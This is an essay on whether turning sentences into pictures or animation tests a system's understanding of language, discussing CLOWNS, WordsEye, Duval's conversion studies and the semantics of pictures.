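# Turning language into images and motion as a test of understanding

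## The claim that turning words into pictures tests understanding

Turning language into images or motion is a way to check whether a computer system has read a description correctly. The system produces a picture or movement from a sentence, and somebody compares the result with the sentence. The check also works in reverse, with the system describing a picture. By the early 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers were using programs with hand-written rules to draw pictures from English sentences. The same check now applies to trained models that generate images and video from written requests. A modality is a form that carries information, here language, still images or motion. A conversion takes an item in one modality and produces something in another that is meant to carry the same content.

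In *The Clowns Microworld* (1975), Robert Simmons, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, described CLOWNS, a program that used explicit rules to turn English sentences, such as "A clown holding a pole balances on his head in a boat," into line drawings. Simmons wrote that the drawing gave "a scientific measuring instrument for the accuracy of the interpretation".

Simmons's reasons mostly concern the person looking at the drawing. Pictures are a "universally understood second language", so anyone can check one, and the display is immediate. He did not think a picture was the only possible check, or even a more accurate one. He said that translating the sentence into logic, the programming language LISP, Russian or Chinese could give the same feedback, and would be necessary for English that nobody can draw. For "a clown on a pedestal", CLOWNS built a list recording that a pedestal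 supports a clown, with the clown's feet attached to the pedestal's top. A LISP programmer could find a mistake in that list as surely as in the drawing, but Simmons had teaching in mind, and a student learning English could find the mistake only in the drawing.

Another argument for pictures, which he did not make, is that a paraphrase in the same language can reuse the original words. A program can produce an acceptable paraphrase by changing only "balances" to "stands balanced". In a line drawing, it can't copy the word "on" and has to put one shape on top of another.

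CLOWNS could illustrate only a narrow range of sentences, as its makers knew. In the longer account of the program, *Semantically Analyzing an English Subset for the Clowns Microworld*, Simmons and Bennett-Novak (1975) gave the next sentence they hoped to illustrate, which described the coconut palm as one of the first plants to appear on a newly formed volcanic island. Palms and islands only needed new drawing routines, but the two researchers thought "first" and "new" posed interesting problems. CLOWNS also worked inside a microworld, a tiny artificial setting that its makers could describe completely: a clown, a pole, a pedestal, a boat, some water, a dock and a lighthouse. In a world that small, everyone knows what a correct drawing contains. Simmons contrasted it with ordinary text, where the situations are too complex for anyone to analyse exhaustively. So the comparison with a measuring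 instrument depends partly on the world being small, and it doesn't automatically apply to a system that accepts any sentence.

### Display, measurement and understanding

Simmons claims that the picture shows how the system interpreted the sentence and measures how accurate that interpretation was. Readers easily add a third claim, that a system which produces the right picture understands the sentence. Each of the three claims needs different evidence.

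The display claim is the most modest. A picture shows the interpretation only as far as the drawing stage is reliable. If a sentence puts a small clown on a large clown's head and the drawing puts him on the large clown's foot, an onlooker sees at once that something went wrong, but the cause is less obvious. In CLOWNS, a separate package of about 650 lines of LISP did the drawing, and a bug there would have spoiled the picture of a sentence that the grammar had analysed correctly.

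The measurement claim is that the quality of the conversion shows how much of the sentence's content survived. Testing this way requires deciding what counts as content and how to score a partial success. If a sentence describes a clown balancing on his head in a boat with a pole in his hand, a drawing that gets everything right except that he stands on his feet keeps most of the content, but it is unclear whether it should score three quarters. Simmons gave no scale, and his vocabulary was small enough that he could manage without one.

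The understanding claim is the strongest of the three, and it doesn't follow from the other two. A record player accurately converts grooves in plastic into music, and nobody credits it with understanding the music. One can reasonably reply that a record player performs one fixed mapping, whereas a system that draws sentences has to handle new combinations of words. But that reply makes newness, rather than conversion, the evidence of understanding. People who design school examinations had noticed the importance of newness about twenty years before CLOWNS.

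### The same idea in education

*Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*, by Benjamin Bloom and colleagues (1956), classifies what schools try to teach and places comprehension just above the knowledge of facts. The first kind of comprehension it lists is translation, which means putting a message "into other language, into other terms, or into another form of communication". Examples include reading a musical score or an architect's plan, and turning geometric ideas from words into "visual or spatial terms". One sample question gives Newton's law of gravitation as a formula and asks which of several graphs shows how the force changes with distance.

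They made only a limited claim for translation. Comprehension in their sense covers the literal message and is not "synonymous with complete understanding". Translation is the most basic part of comprehension, since it mostly gives meaning to the pieces of a message one at a time. Grasping how the pieces relate belongs to a further skill that they called interpretation. A drawing could show a recognizable clown, pole and boat and still wrongly have the pole balancing on the clown.

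They also caution that students may answer from memory. One sample question states Coulomb's law of electrostatic attraction in words and asks for the matching equation. A student can work out the equation from the words or simply recall it, and the answer looks the same either way. Whether the question tests translation or recall therefore depends on what the class has already covered. The problem is greater with trained models. An examiner can ask the teacher what was in the lessons, but it is much harder to find out whether a model's training pictures included something very close to a clown upside down in a boat.

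Besides the risk that students succeed from memory, Bloom and colleagues recognized that a failed conversion can hide a skill. A question meant to test whether students can apply a principle doesn't work when many of them cannot translate a term in it, such as "Doppler effect". Those students lose the marks at the first step, and the examiner learns nothing about whether they can apply the principle.

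In *A Cognitive Analysis of Problems of Comprehension in a Learning of Mathematics* (2006), Raymond Duval, a French researcher on how people learn mathematics, distinguished two ways of transforming a representation. A treatment stays within one form of representation, while a conversion changes the form but keeps the object the same. In *An Operational Approach to Conceptual Understanding Using Semiotic Theory*, McGee (2017) gives simplifying 2y = 20 + 4x to y = 10 + 2x as an example of a treatment, and going from "we start with 20 and increase by 10 each year" to y = 20 + 10x as an example of a conversion. Duval's forms are narrower than modalities, so he counts going from words to algebra as a conversion even when both are on the same page. He found that treatment and conversion are "two separate sources of incomprehension", and he called conversion "the deciding factor for learning".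 He thought teachers tend to miss the difficulty with conversion because they mistake it for a failure to grasp the concept.

Some conversions are nearly mechanical. In the expanded Spanish version of the paper, *Un análisis cognitivo de problemas de comprensión en el aprendizaje de las matemáticas*, Duval compares two descriptions of points on a graph. In "the points whose vertical coordinate is greater than their horizontal coordinate", each phrase has its own symbol, in the same order, which gives y > x. In "the points whose two coordinates have the same sign", no symbol means "have the same sign". The student has to notice that two numbers share a sign exactly when their product is positive before writing xy > 0 (this leaves out points where a coordinate is zero). Duval gives three conditions that make a conversion easy: each meaningful unit on one side matches one on the other, each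 unit has only one possible match, and the order stays the same. "A clown on a pedestal" comes close to meeting all three when the target is a drawing, but the "first" in "one of the first plants" has no matching shape.

The direction of translation also matters. Duval gave students aged 15 and 16, who had just had lessons on linear functions, the graph of a straight line and asked them to pick its equation from a list. 60% chose correctly for y = x, but only 25% did for y = 2x. He says more than 90% would have succeeded with both if he had asked them to draw the graphs from the equations, though he did not measure this. His explanation is that students can draw a graph by following one rule, which is to mark a point for each pair of numbers, whereas finding the equation requires them to see which visual features of the line matter, such as its steepness, and to know which part of the equation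 each feature corresponds to.

He cites Pavlopoulou's 1993 study of 144 linear algebra students for measurements in both directions. The students moved between arrays of numbers, drawings of vectors as arrows, and equations that write each vector as a combination of two vectors.

| Forms | From the first to the second | From the second to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Number arrays and drawings, two dimensions | 83% | 34% |
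| Number arrays and drawings, three dimensions | 68% | 35% |
| Equations and number arrays | 72% | 7% |
| Equations and drawings | 40% | 5% |

The difficulty of translating between two forms depends on the direction. Students were quite good at turning equations into number arrays but almost never managed the reverse. In every pair that included a drawing, producing the drawing was easier than reading it. These results come from school mathematics, and I'd be wary of expecting the same ordering from a machine, but they do mean that a score for one direction is a poor guide to the other. The point-by-point rule is also a problem for the claim that drawing tests understanding, since a student could follow it and draw a flawless graph with no idea what a function is.

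Duval claims that failure to turn graphs into equations is totally independent of understanding the concept of function. He also conjectures that mathematical understanding requires coordinating at least two forms of representation. These two statements seem to conflict. Perhaps the best reading is that a student can have a partial understanding tied to a single form, and that conversion tasks reveal this limit.

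McGee goes further and uses skill at conversion as an indicator of understanding. His evidence comes from two comparisons of university calculus classes, where one group in each had met more forms of representation and had explored the links between them. In the first comparison, that group succeeded on over 75% of the less familiar treatments and conversions, against under 15% for the other group, and it also did better on ordinary examination questions (63% against 37%). This supports him, but the groups were taught differently, which could have raised both scores independently. The second comparison gave more mixed results. The first group again did far better on conversion tasks, 58% against 4%. But when an examination question asked for the derivatives of a formula, which requires only treatment, it scored 83% and the other group 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant.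 McGee could fairly answer that differentiating by rule is a procedure and that understanding requires more, but this would make conversion part of the definition of understanding, so it could no longer serve as independent evidence for it.

### Grounding, and three senses of "understand"

Duval uses a work of art to explain why he gives conversion so much weight in mathematics. In 1965 Joseph Kosuth exhibited a chair beside a photograph of the chair and a dictionary entry for the word "chair". Visitors can tell that the photograph and the entry concern the same thing because they know chairs. The number four can be represented by numerals, dots, fingers or words, but the number itself can't be exhibited beside them. This is why Duval (2017) argues in *How To Learn To Understand Mathematics?* that mathematics depends at its core on recognizing one object in representations "whose respective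 contents have nothing in common with each other".

Duval was writing about pupils, but a computer system that has only ever received sentences and pictures seems to be in roughly the same position with chairs and clowns as pupils are with numbers. It has several representations and no access to the thing itself. With only sentences, it would be worse off. Someone who knows no Chinese and looks up a Chinese word in a dictionary written entirely in Chinese finds only more Chinese words to look up, and never gets from the words to an actual chair. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for, as opposed to its connections with other symbols. Pictures seem to provide this connection, but people disagree about whether they do or only add illustrations to the dictionary.

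Much of that dispute is about the meaning of "understand", which people use in at least three senses. In one sense, understanding means acting correctly. STUDENT, a 1960s program that solved algebra problems written in English, came with a definition of this kind. According to that definition, which the online history of programming languages HOPL reproduces, a computer understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions about the information in them. By a similar standard, CLOWNS understood its sentences about clowns. A correct picture is direct evidence of understanding in this sense, at least for the sentence it depicts.

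Understanding can also mean having a usable inner representation of the situation. Something inside the system stands for the clown, the boat and the relation between them, and the system can use it for tasks other than drawing, such as working out what is underneath the clown or where he ends up once the boat has sailed to the lighthouse. Two systems could produce identical drawings, one from such a representation and the other from a stored picture with nearly the same caption. The representation in CLOWNS could be inspected because Simmons and Bennett-Novak had designed it. Nobody wrote the inner workings of a trained model by hand, so a tester has to infer them, and one correct picture is weak evidence. Correct pictures for many unfamiliar sentences, together with correct answers about the same scenes, are stronger evidence.

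The remaining sense of understanding is meaning something by the words, so that "clown" is about clowns for the system itself and not only for the people who look at the output. Grounding matters here because it connects words to something other than words. In CLOWNS, the noun "clown" was a routine that drew a clown, so the word was connected to a shape on a screen. A person who draws badly would do worse than CLOWNS on Simmons's test and still mean clowns by the word.

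## What a picture must settle that a sentence leaves open

Drawing a sentence takes more than replacing each word with a shape, because the sentence leaves out details that whoever draws it must supply. "A clown on a pedestal" could describe a clown who is standing, sitting, lying down or balancing on one arm, but a drawing has to show him in one position.

Most of the list that Simmons's program built for this phrase came from somewhere other than the words.

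| What the drawer must settle | What CLOWNS used | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which object holds up the other | The pedestal supports the clown | The word "on" |
| Where they touch | The clown's feet meet the pedestal's top | How people usually stand on things |
| How big each one is | A size value of 3 for both | A default |
| Which way each one points | A heading for both | A default |
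| What a clown looks like | A short drawing program | The programmer's idea of a clown |

Drawing the clown on his feet is only a habit. Another of Simmons's sentences has a clown "on his arm on a pedestal", so "on" by itself can't require feet. A person drawing the scene makes the same decisions but knows more about pedestals and clowns. A drawing can go wrong because the program misread the sentence, or because it made a silly choice where the sentence gave no help. For example, a program could draw the clown as tall as the lighthouse and the pedestal as small as a matchbox without contradicting the words "a clown on a pedestal".

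The philosopher Gabriel Greenberg thinks pictures cannot avoid this kind of detail. His *Semantics of Pictorial Space* (2021) discusses an engraving of Timbuktu with two people sitting in the foreground. The engraving shows their posture and their angle and distance from the viewer, none of which is implied by the sentence "two people are sitting down". But pictures leave things open too. A black-and-white drawing usually gives no colours, and no picture shows what lies behind its objects or outside its frame.

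### A condition for a faithful picture

In formal semantics, which uses logic to describe meaning, knowing what a sentence means is knowing the conditions under which it is true. For a sentence S, let M(S) be the set of situations in which S is true.

Linguists and philosophers have used geometry to extend this approach to pictures. In Greenberg's simplest case, straight lines run from every visible part of a three-dimensional scene to the point from which it is viewed. A flat surface, the picture plane, cuts across these lines. Each line leaves a mark where it crosses the plane, black if it comes from an edge and white if it comes from a surface. The result is a line drawing in perspective. If w is the situation and v is the viewpoint (the point together with the position of the plane), then proj(w, v) = P means that w produces picture P when seen from v.

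A situation and a viewpoint give exactly one picture, but many situations can give the same picture. Patel-Grosz, Mascarenhas and colleagues, in *Super Linguistics*, use this to define truth for pictures: P is true in w, relative to v and a system of projection, when w projects to P from v. The situations that P could show are then

C(P) = {w : proj(w, v) = P for some viewpoint v}.

By geometry alone, an enormous number of scenes could produce the same picture. A line drawing of a cube could also come from countless other shapes. Greenberg therefore treats projection as a necessary condition on what a picture shows, and leaves the rest to things like the artist's intentions and the viewer's perception and reasoning. The linguist Dorit Abusch gives a similar example in *Applying Discourse Semantics and Pragmatics to Co-reference in Picture Sequences*, using a panel from the wordless Japanese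 comic *Gon* in which a small dinosaur kicks a young eagle. The geometry guarantees only that the thing being kicked is eagle-shaped, so it might be a statue.

Readers ignore the statue unless something suggests one. Let B be the situations that fit ordinary assumptions of this sort: clown-shaped things are clowns, and a figure whose feet meet the top of the pedestal is not a distant giant on a hill behind it. A picture P is then faithful to a sentence S when

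C(P) ∩ B ⊆ M(S),

which means that S is true in every situation that P could reasonably be showing. There must also be at least one such situation. Otherwise a drawing of an impossible object, which no situation could produce, would count as faithful to every sentence.

This condition rules out drawings that leave the clown's position ambiguous. If a crate hides his legs and the top of the pedestal, he could be standing on the pedestal or on a ladder behind it, so the drawing is compatible with the sentence but not faithful to it. The condition does allow extra details. A drawing of a clown on a pedestal with three elephants and a thunderstorm is faithful, because the sentence is still true in every situation the drawing could show. A tester might reasonably mark the elephants down as irrelevant, but not as unfaithful to the sentence.

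Words like "left", which CLOWNS represented with a relation called LEFTOF, depend on viewpoint. A boat that is left of the dock for someone on shore is right of it for someone out on the water, so for these words a tester has to pair each situation with a viewpoint. *Possible worlds semantics for pictures* (2015) uses sentences that describe pictures to argue more generally that a theory of what pictures mean should include a distinguished viewpoint.

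### Why drawing adds information and describing drops it

Because the drawer has settled so many details, C(P) is normally far smaller than M(S), even before the ordinary assumptions shrink it further. It may contain only standing clowns of one build, seen from one side. If information consists in ruling out situations, drawing a sentence adds information. Describing a picture usually loses information, since a true description holds in the situations the picture could show and in a great many others. Drawing a sentence and then describing the picture may well produce a different sentence.

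Young, Lai and colleagues (2014), in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, built a data set around this relation. They defined the visual denotation of a sentence s as the set of images that s truthfully describes. With U as the whole collection of images,

D(s) = {i ∈ U : s is a truthful description of i}.

Drawing a sentence s then means producing an image in D(s), and describing an image means finding a sentence whose set contains it. Every image of a poodle running on the beach is also an image of a dog running, so the more specific sentence has the smaller set.

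One collection had 31,783 photographs of everyday scenes, each described independently by five people. For a photograph of a man in a suit and yellow tie, one person wrote that he was rubbing the back of his neck, and another that he was giving a frustrated look. Neither sentence follows from the other. A computer program then shortened the captions by rule, for example from "red shirt" to "shirt", which produced about 1.75 million expressions, of which 230,811 applied to more than one photograph.

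A description can also add information. One of the five describers wrote that the man was working in a "financial environment", probably guessing from his suit. The problem would have been worse if the photographers had written the captions, because they write things like "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula", which nobody could tell from the image. Young and colleagues used describers who knew nothing about the particular people and places.

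*Natural Language Semantics With Pictures* (2019) treats images as models in the logician's sense, small worlds in which one can check whether sentences are true. This works for much of what people say about photographs, but a photograph is less complete than a world. A man with his hands in his pockets either is or isn't wearing a ring, and a photograph of him doesn't show which. The image sets that Young and colleagues compiled have a further gap, because they reflect only what people happened to write. "Play soccer" has 234 images and "soccer game" has 119. A picture missing from a sentence's set may still match the sentence.

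### Climbing or sliding

The faithfulness condition depends heavily on ordinary assumptions. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) describes a picture of an old man walking up a steep path, leaning on a stick, and asks whether it wouldn't look just the same if the man were sliding downhill in that position. By geometry alone, C(P) contains both climbers and sliders, so the picture is not faithful to "an old man is climbing a hill".

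The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this example in 1975 against the theory that people think in mental images. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he concluded that a picture can be true or false only when someone adds a description such as "he is climbing". Many philosophers now dispute this. Nyíri (2006), in *Wittgenstein's philosophy of pictures*, also points out that Fodor left off the end of the remark. Wittgenstein then says that a Martian might describe the picture as a man sliding, and that he doesn't need to explain why we don't describe it that way. Nyíri takes this to mean that people can misread pictures, but that a great many pictures are unambiguous because of their settled place in our lives.

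The photograph captions fit Nyíri's reading. A still photograph of someone on a staircase has the same ambiguity as the old man on the path. Among photographs with a caption about walking up stairs, 32% also had one that used "ascend", and none had one that used "descend". Among those with a caption about walking down stairs, 30.8% also had one that used "descend", and none had one that used "ascend". People describing the same photograph separately did not contradict each other about the direction. They could all have been wrong, since the person might have been standing still, but the faithfulness condition requires only shared assumptions, which they evidently had.

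People who check a program's drawing rely on their own idea of what is ordinary. A program that had learned different assumptions could draw a picture that it would interpret correctly but they would not.

Motion settles the old man's case because a film shows whether he gets higher. *Indexing across media* (Rooth and Abusch, 2019) gives a version of picture semantics that includes time, so a picture's content is a set of triples of a world, a time and a viewpoint. A film then has to match the situation at each successive moment, so a film of the man climbing rules out situations in which he is sliding. It may still leave open whether he is climbing to get home or to get away from somebody.

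### Which fact the picture is for

Fodor's other complaint was that a picture doesn't show which of the facts in it someone is asserting. A drawing of a fat clown standing on a pedestal shows that he is fat, that he is standing and that he is on a pedestal, while the sentence "the clown is fat" states only the first of these.

Greenberg replies to this sort of worry by separating what a picture expresses from what someone uses it to convey. If you ask what he had for breakfast and he sends you a detailed drawing, he is telling you he had toast with butter and jam. The drawing also expresses the shape of the toast and the position of the crumbs, and he could have used it to tell you about those. The drawing as a whole is accurate or inaccurate, whatever he meant to convey. Maier, in *Picturing words*, likewise holds that pictures can be true or false of a state of affairs.

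This seems right when the tester already has the sentence. She knows from it to look at the clown's weight, so the pedestal doesn't mislead her. Fodor's complaint is stronger when someone has only the picture and must work out which sentence it came from.

The tester can single out the fat clown's weight without words by adding a picture of a clown who differs only in being thin. Nyíri reports a similar case from Wittgenstein, a figure that one can see as either a white cross on black or a black cross on white. Someone could draw attention to the two ways of seeing it by pointing alternately to a separate white cross and a separate black one, and Wittgenstein could imagine a child responding to this before it could talk. Pairs can also test a system. If it draws "the clown is fat" and "the clown is thin" but gives both clowns the same build, it has not used the adjective, however good each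 drawing looks.

A caption would also single out the fact, but it wouldn't test understanding, because a system that prints "the clown is fat" under its drawing has only copied the sentence.

Comparing a system's drawings for a pair of sentences doesn't test whether it understood the purpose of each sentence. Wittgenstein imagines a picture of a boxer in a certain stance, which people could use to tell someone how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood. "Stand like this" and "He stood like this" would naturally get the same drawing, so the drawing can't show whether the system noticed that the first is an instruction.

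### Words without a picture of their own

Young and colleagues limited their definition to sentences that describe particular events and contain no negation. That leaves out a good deal of English.

**Negation.** Anyone can negate a sentence, but no standard operation turns a picture into its negation. The philosophers Tim Crane and Mark Sainsbury conclude from this that pictures have a different kind of content from sentences. *Pictures Have Propositional Content* accepts the observation but rejects the conclusion, because a limit on what pictures can express doesn't show that the content they do express is of a different kind.

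For testing, the limit matters more than the conclusion. "The clown is not on the pedestal" does have faithful pictures, such as a clown standing next to an empty pedestal. But that drawing is just as faithful to "the clown is next to the pedestal", so it is weak evidence that the drawer dealt with "not". "There is no clown" is harder. A drawing of an empty pedestal leaves open what is behind the pedestal or outside the frame, and it is faithful only if the sentence concerns the visible scene. Crossing out a drawn clown would be clear enough, but only to viewers who know the convention. Actions can do better than still pictures. Nyíri quotes a remark of Wittgenstein's that someone could show he understood "The book is not red" by throwing away the red when preparing a model. (How well trained image generators obey a "no" is a question for experiments.)

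A sentence can be about triangles in general, but any drawn triangle has particular angles. John Locke wrote of a general idea of a triangle that has no particular shape, and George Berkeley replied that he could form no such idea. Berkeley's solution was that one triangle can stand for all of them if the reasoning doesn't depend on its particular features, so the generality lies in how people use the drawing. A picture can show that "every clown in the ring is on a pedestal" by including the whole ring, but "clowns like boats" isn't limited to a group that a picture could show in full.

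**"Might".** A picture of a clown leaning dangerously suggests that he might fall, but it fits "the clown is leaning" equally well. Comics can show a character's point of view, and *Shifting perspectives in pictorial narratives* studies how they represent attitudes such as belief. In *The Formal Semantics of Free Perception in Pictorial Narratives*, Abusch and Rooth analyse pairs of panels in which the first shows a character looking and the second shows what the character sees. Their analysis adds operators that do not appear on the page, so readers have to infer that the second panel is somebody's view. Sequences of pictures can therefore represent belief and perception, but this doesn't obviously help with "the clown might fall" when nobody in the picture is thinking about it.

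A sequence of pictures can leave open whether two panels show the same character and whether one event caused the next. In *Gon*, the dinosaur kicks a small eagle in one panel, and in the next a small eagle bounces down a cliff. Abusch points out that the geometry allows two different eagles, but readers assume there is only one, as the artist intends. In English, writing "an eagle" both times would suggest two birds, because the writer could have used "the eagle" the second time. The comic has no special way to draw "the same eagle", so nothing stops readers from assuming it. They must also assume that the kick caused the fall.

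Even keeping track of an object in a picture can require a word. If only the lid of a shoebox faces the viewer, the same patch of the drawing could stand for the lid or the whole box, so Abusch's notation attaches a label such as "shoebox" to specify which. A film of the kick would make the cause plain to anyone with ordinary beliefs about kicking, but it would not convey the cause given in "the eagle fell because it was careless".

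**Abstract nouns.** Albrecht Dürer's *Praying Hands* depicts two hands and symbolizes prayer, and perhaps faith. *Pictures Have Propositional Content* uses the drawing to distinguish depicting from symbolizing. Someone who didn't know the gesture would see only two hands pressed together. A system that draws such hands for "faith" has shown that it knows the symbol, but it could have looked that up in a dictionary of symbols.

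### The picturable part of English

Simmons called part of English "picturable" but didn't say exactly where its boundary lay. The faithfulness condition suggests one way to find it, which is to replace a word in a sentence and see whether the set of faithful pictures changes. In "a clown on a pedestal", changing "on" to "under" changes the set completely, so a drawing can test "on". Changing "but" to "and" in "the clown is fat but happy" does not change the set, because the two sentences are true in the same situations, so no drawing can show that a system understood "but".

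By this standard, a still picture can test the names of visible things, their number, visible properties and arrangement. Motion adds direction, order and the simpler kinds of physical cause. A picture can also test denials and general claims about a scene it shows completely, but the evidence is weak unless the tester also has a contrasting picture. Pictures can convey possibilities, reasons and most abstract nouns only through conventions or words. The translation into logic that Simmons suggested is a better check for these, since it can keep a symbol for "might" that a specialist can find.

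Some words that CLOWNS couldn't draw can still be pictured. Simmons had not attempted "circus", "party" or "ballgame", because each involves many processes, only some of which happen in a fixed order, and he thought they were the most exciting next step. He also mentioned "a clown sailed from the lighthouse to the dock and returned by bus". The last frame shows a clown at the lighthouse, just as it would if he had never left, so testing "returned" requires the whole sequence.

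## Drawing and animating sentences by explicit rules

Simmons credited Terry Winograd's 1972 program, rather than CLOWNS, as the first to draw what a sentence describes, leaving aside early work "largely lost in the archives of corporate memos". Winograd's program let people command and question a simulated robot hand in a world of toy blocks. CLOWNS is simple enough that a reader can follow how it turns a sentence into a picture. The sentence "A clown on his head sails a boat from the dock to the lighthouse" uses most of the program's parts.

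### One sentence through CLOWNS

The grammar in CLOWNS is a kind of flow chart that the computer scientist William Woods devised. Its arrows lead from one part of a sentence to the next. An arrow may require a particular kind of word, such as a noun, or send the program into a smaller chart for a whole phrase. After matching "a clown", the program creates a record of a clown, marked as singular and indefinite.

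The program next reads "on his head" and has to find out what the phrase belongs to. It runs a function for "on" with each noun and verb it has read so far. For a clown and his own head, the function makes the head the point he rests on. For a clown and a pedestal, it makes the pedestal support the clown. For a nose and a pedestal, it returns nothing, because a nose is not a separate object in this world, and the program tries the next candidate. Simmons and Bennett-Novak ran these functions during parsing because checking meaning early rules out many readings that grammar alone would allow.

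The verb "sail" has its own function, which supplies two defaults, water to travel on and a boat to travel in, and passes them to a general movement function called MOVE*. MOVE* then uses simple tests to assign roles to the phrases. An animate subject is the agent, a place after "from" is the source, and a place after "to" is the goal. This sentence mentions a boat, but the defaults matter in another example, where the clown sails from Como to Menaggio with no mention of a boat or water.

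MOVE* also builds what Simmons and Bennett-Novak call a process model, which lists the relations that hold at each stage.

| Stage | Relations |
|---|---|
| Throughout | The water supports the boat, the boat supports the clown, and the water lies right of the dock and left of the lighthouse |
| Start | The boat is right of the dock |
| Middle | The boat is between the dock and the lighthouse |
| End | The boat is left of the lighthouse |

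At each stage the program deletes the relation that no longer holds, adds the new one and redraws the scene. The verb is therefore a small program that edits a description of the scene, and the voyage consists of three still pictures.

The program still has to turn the relations into positions on a screen. Every object has a drawing routine with a starting point, a heading, a size and some contact points, such as a clown's feet and head. The program places the lowest object first, then shifts and turns each object above it until the contact points meet. To put the clown on his head, it uses trigonometry to find the starting point and heading that leave his head at, say, (500, 100) with his centre of gravity above it. Finally, it scales the scene to fit the screen. All of this took less than a second.

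Simmons and Bennett-Novak admit that some of the rules are arbitrary. "A beside B" always puts B to the right of A, with the two touching. The rules for MOVE* similarly put the source on the left and the goal on the right, so every boat sails rightwards. If the clown sailed from the lighthouse to the dock, the lighthouse and the dock would swap places. Each set of pictures would be faithful to its own sentence, but the two sets would be inconsistent about where the landmarks are.

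### WordsEye

In *WordsEye*, Coyne and Sproat (2001) gave up motion for a much larger vocabulary. Their program turned text into still 3D scenes using about 2,000 ready-made models, with entries for about 1,300 nouns and 2,300 verbs. They wanted to let people make 3D pictures without learning specialist software, not to test understanding, but the program still had to interpret each sentence before it could draw anything.

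WordsEye parses the text and converts the result into a dependency structure that records which words depend on which others. In "the large naughty black cat", all three adjectives depend on "cat". WordsEye can draw a large black cat but has no way to show that it is naughty, so it skips that adjective, and viewers can't tell from the picture that a word was left out.

The program next lists the objects, actions, properties and relations in the text, and depiction rules turn each one into instructions for the scene. The rule for "kick" has several cases. If the object is more than three feet long and has no destination, as in "John kicked the car", it stays on the ground in front of John's foot. A football goes in the air just above his foot. In "John kicked the football to Mary", the ball appears between them, and Mary faces John from ten feet away with her arms ready to catch it. The program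 marks her pose and position as tentative. If the text adds that Mary is 20 feet to the left of John and 30 feet behind him, those distances replace the defaults.

How the system places objects for a preposition depends on their shapes. Each model has invisible markers for areas such as its top surface, its hollow interior or the space beneath it. Given "The elephant is under the chair", the system puts the elephant between the chair's legs, possibly after shrinking it, or balances the chair on the elephant's back. Other rules add what a reader would assume. If a lamp is on the table and a glass is next to the lamp, the system puts the glass on the table too, although the text doesn't specify this.

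WordsEye also depicts things that can't be seen. It draws a thought bubble for "think" or "believe" and a red circle with a slash for "not", and it can combine the two. For "John thinks the cat is not on the table", the slashed circle goes inside John's thought bubble. For "John does not believe the radio is green", it goes around John and his bubble together. A viewer who knows these conventions can therefore check what the program applied "not" to, which would be hard to show in a picture without symbols. When WordsEye has no model for a word, it puts the word itself in the scene in 3D letters, which is useless as a test because it only copies the word from the sentence.

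### The 2018 evaluation

In *Evaluating the WordsEye Text-to-Scene System* (2018), Ulinski, Coyne and Hirschberg compared Google's image search with a later version of the program, which had about 3,000 models and 15,000 nouns. To collect imaginative sentences, they gave online workers short lists of words from WordsEye's vocabulary and asked for a sentence of up to twelve words that used something from each list. They kept 209 sentences, including "The large prawn is on top of the stool." For realistic sentences, they took 250 captions from an existing collection, such as "A man is standing next to a yellow sports car."

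For each sentence, workers chose the best of four search results and the best of four WordsEye pictures. Three workers then rated each winner from 1 (completely correct) to 5 (completely incorrect), and three chose between the two winners.

| | Imaginative sentences | Realistic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WordsEye, average rating (lower is better) | 2.58 | 2.54 |
| Image search, average rating | 3.82 | 1.87 |
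| Sentences where most workers chose WordsEye | 85.6% | 16.4% |

Image search can only return existing pictures, and few people have photographed a prawn on a stool. WordsEye did about equally well on both sets, as expected of a program that assembles each scene from parts. Its averages were about halfway between "mostly correct" and "partially correct".

The realistic score overstates WordsEye's ability, though, because the program could produce a scene for only about a third of the captions, and the researchers left out the rest. They excluded most captions with action verbs because this version could not pose its characters. The imaginative sentences were also within the program's range, since the workers had built them from its vocabulary. The direct votes are a poor measure of correctness too. Image search had the better rating on 42 imaginative sentences, but workers still preferred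 the WordsEye picture for 24 of them, perhaps because they felt that an odd sentence called for an odd-looking picture.

Ulinski and colleagues then traced the faults in every WordsEye picture rated worse than 2 to parts of the program. The percentages below are shares of all the sentences in each set, and one picture could have several faults.

| Where the fault lay | Imaginative | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
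| Camera position and rendering | 42.1% | 6.8% |
| Choosing materials, backgrounds and layout | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Placing objects according to the constraints | 4.3% | 21.2% |
| Working out the meaning from the grammar | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Stored facts about words and objects | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Missing or unsuitable 3D models | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Parsing | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Working out what words like "it" refer to | 0.5% | 2.0% |

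The camera caused most of the trouble with imaginative sentences. These often combined something tiny with something huge, and the program pulled the camera back so far to fit everything in that the tiny thing almost disappeared. The program could therefore interpret a sentence perfectly and still get a bad rating, a problem with judging understanding from pictures that had already come up with the CLOWNS drawing package. The parser looks very reliable here, but the researchers had already thrown out captions it couldn't handle.

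### Verbs that a computer can run

WordsEye shows an action as a still pose. An animation has to show the action from start to finish, so its makers need a definition of the verb that a computer can carry out. Minhua Ma and Paul McKevitt at the University of Ulster worked on this problem with CONFUCIUS, a storytelling system that animates human figures from single sentences containing an action verb.

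CONFUCIUS stores the meanings of action verbs in a knowledge base that, according to *Semantic representation of events in 3D animation*, pairs verbs with the visual depictions they evoke. Its figures move by keyframing, in which an animator sets poses at particular moments and the computer fills in the movement between them. *Building character animation for intelligent storytelling with the H-Anim standard* (Ma and McKevitt, 2003) reports that the figures can also find their own paths and react to collisions. Ma and McKevitt play motions on separate animation channels to show actions that overlap in time.

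CONFUCIUS also required a new way of classifying verbs. In linguistics, a verb's valency is the number of participants its grammar requires. In *Visual semantics and ontology of eventive verbs*, Ma and McKevitt (2005) introduced visual valency, the number of participants an animation has to show, as the main criterion for classifying verbs. The two numbers can differ. "The clown is eating" has one grammatical participant, but an animator also has to show food.

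James Pustejovsky, a linguist at Brandeis University, and his colleague Nikhil Krishnaswamy used this kind of gap to study verbs. Their 2016 paper, *Generating Simulations of Motion Events from Verbal Descriptions*, calls a simulation a conceptual "debugger" for the meanings of motion verbs. If two verbs differ in meaning, their simulations should look different, and writing the code forces the researcher to specify the difference.

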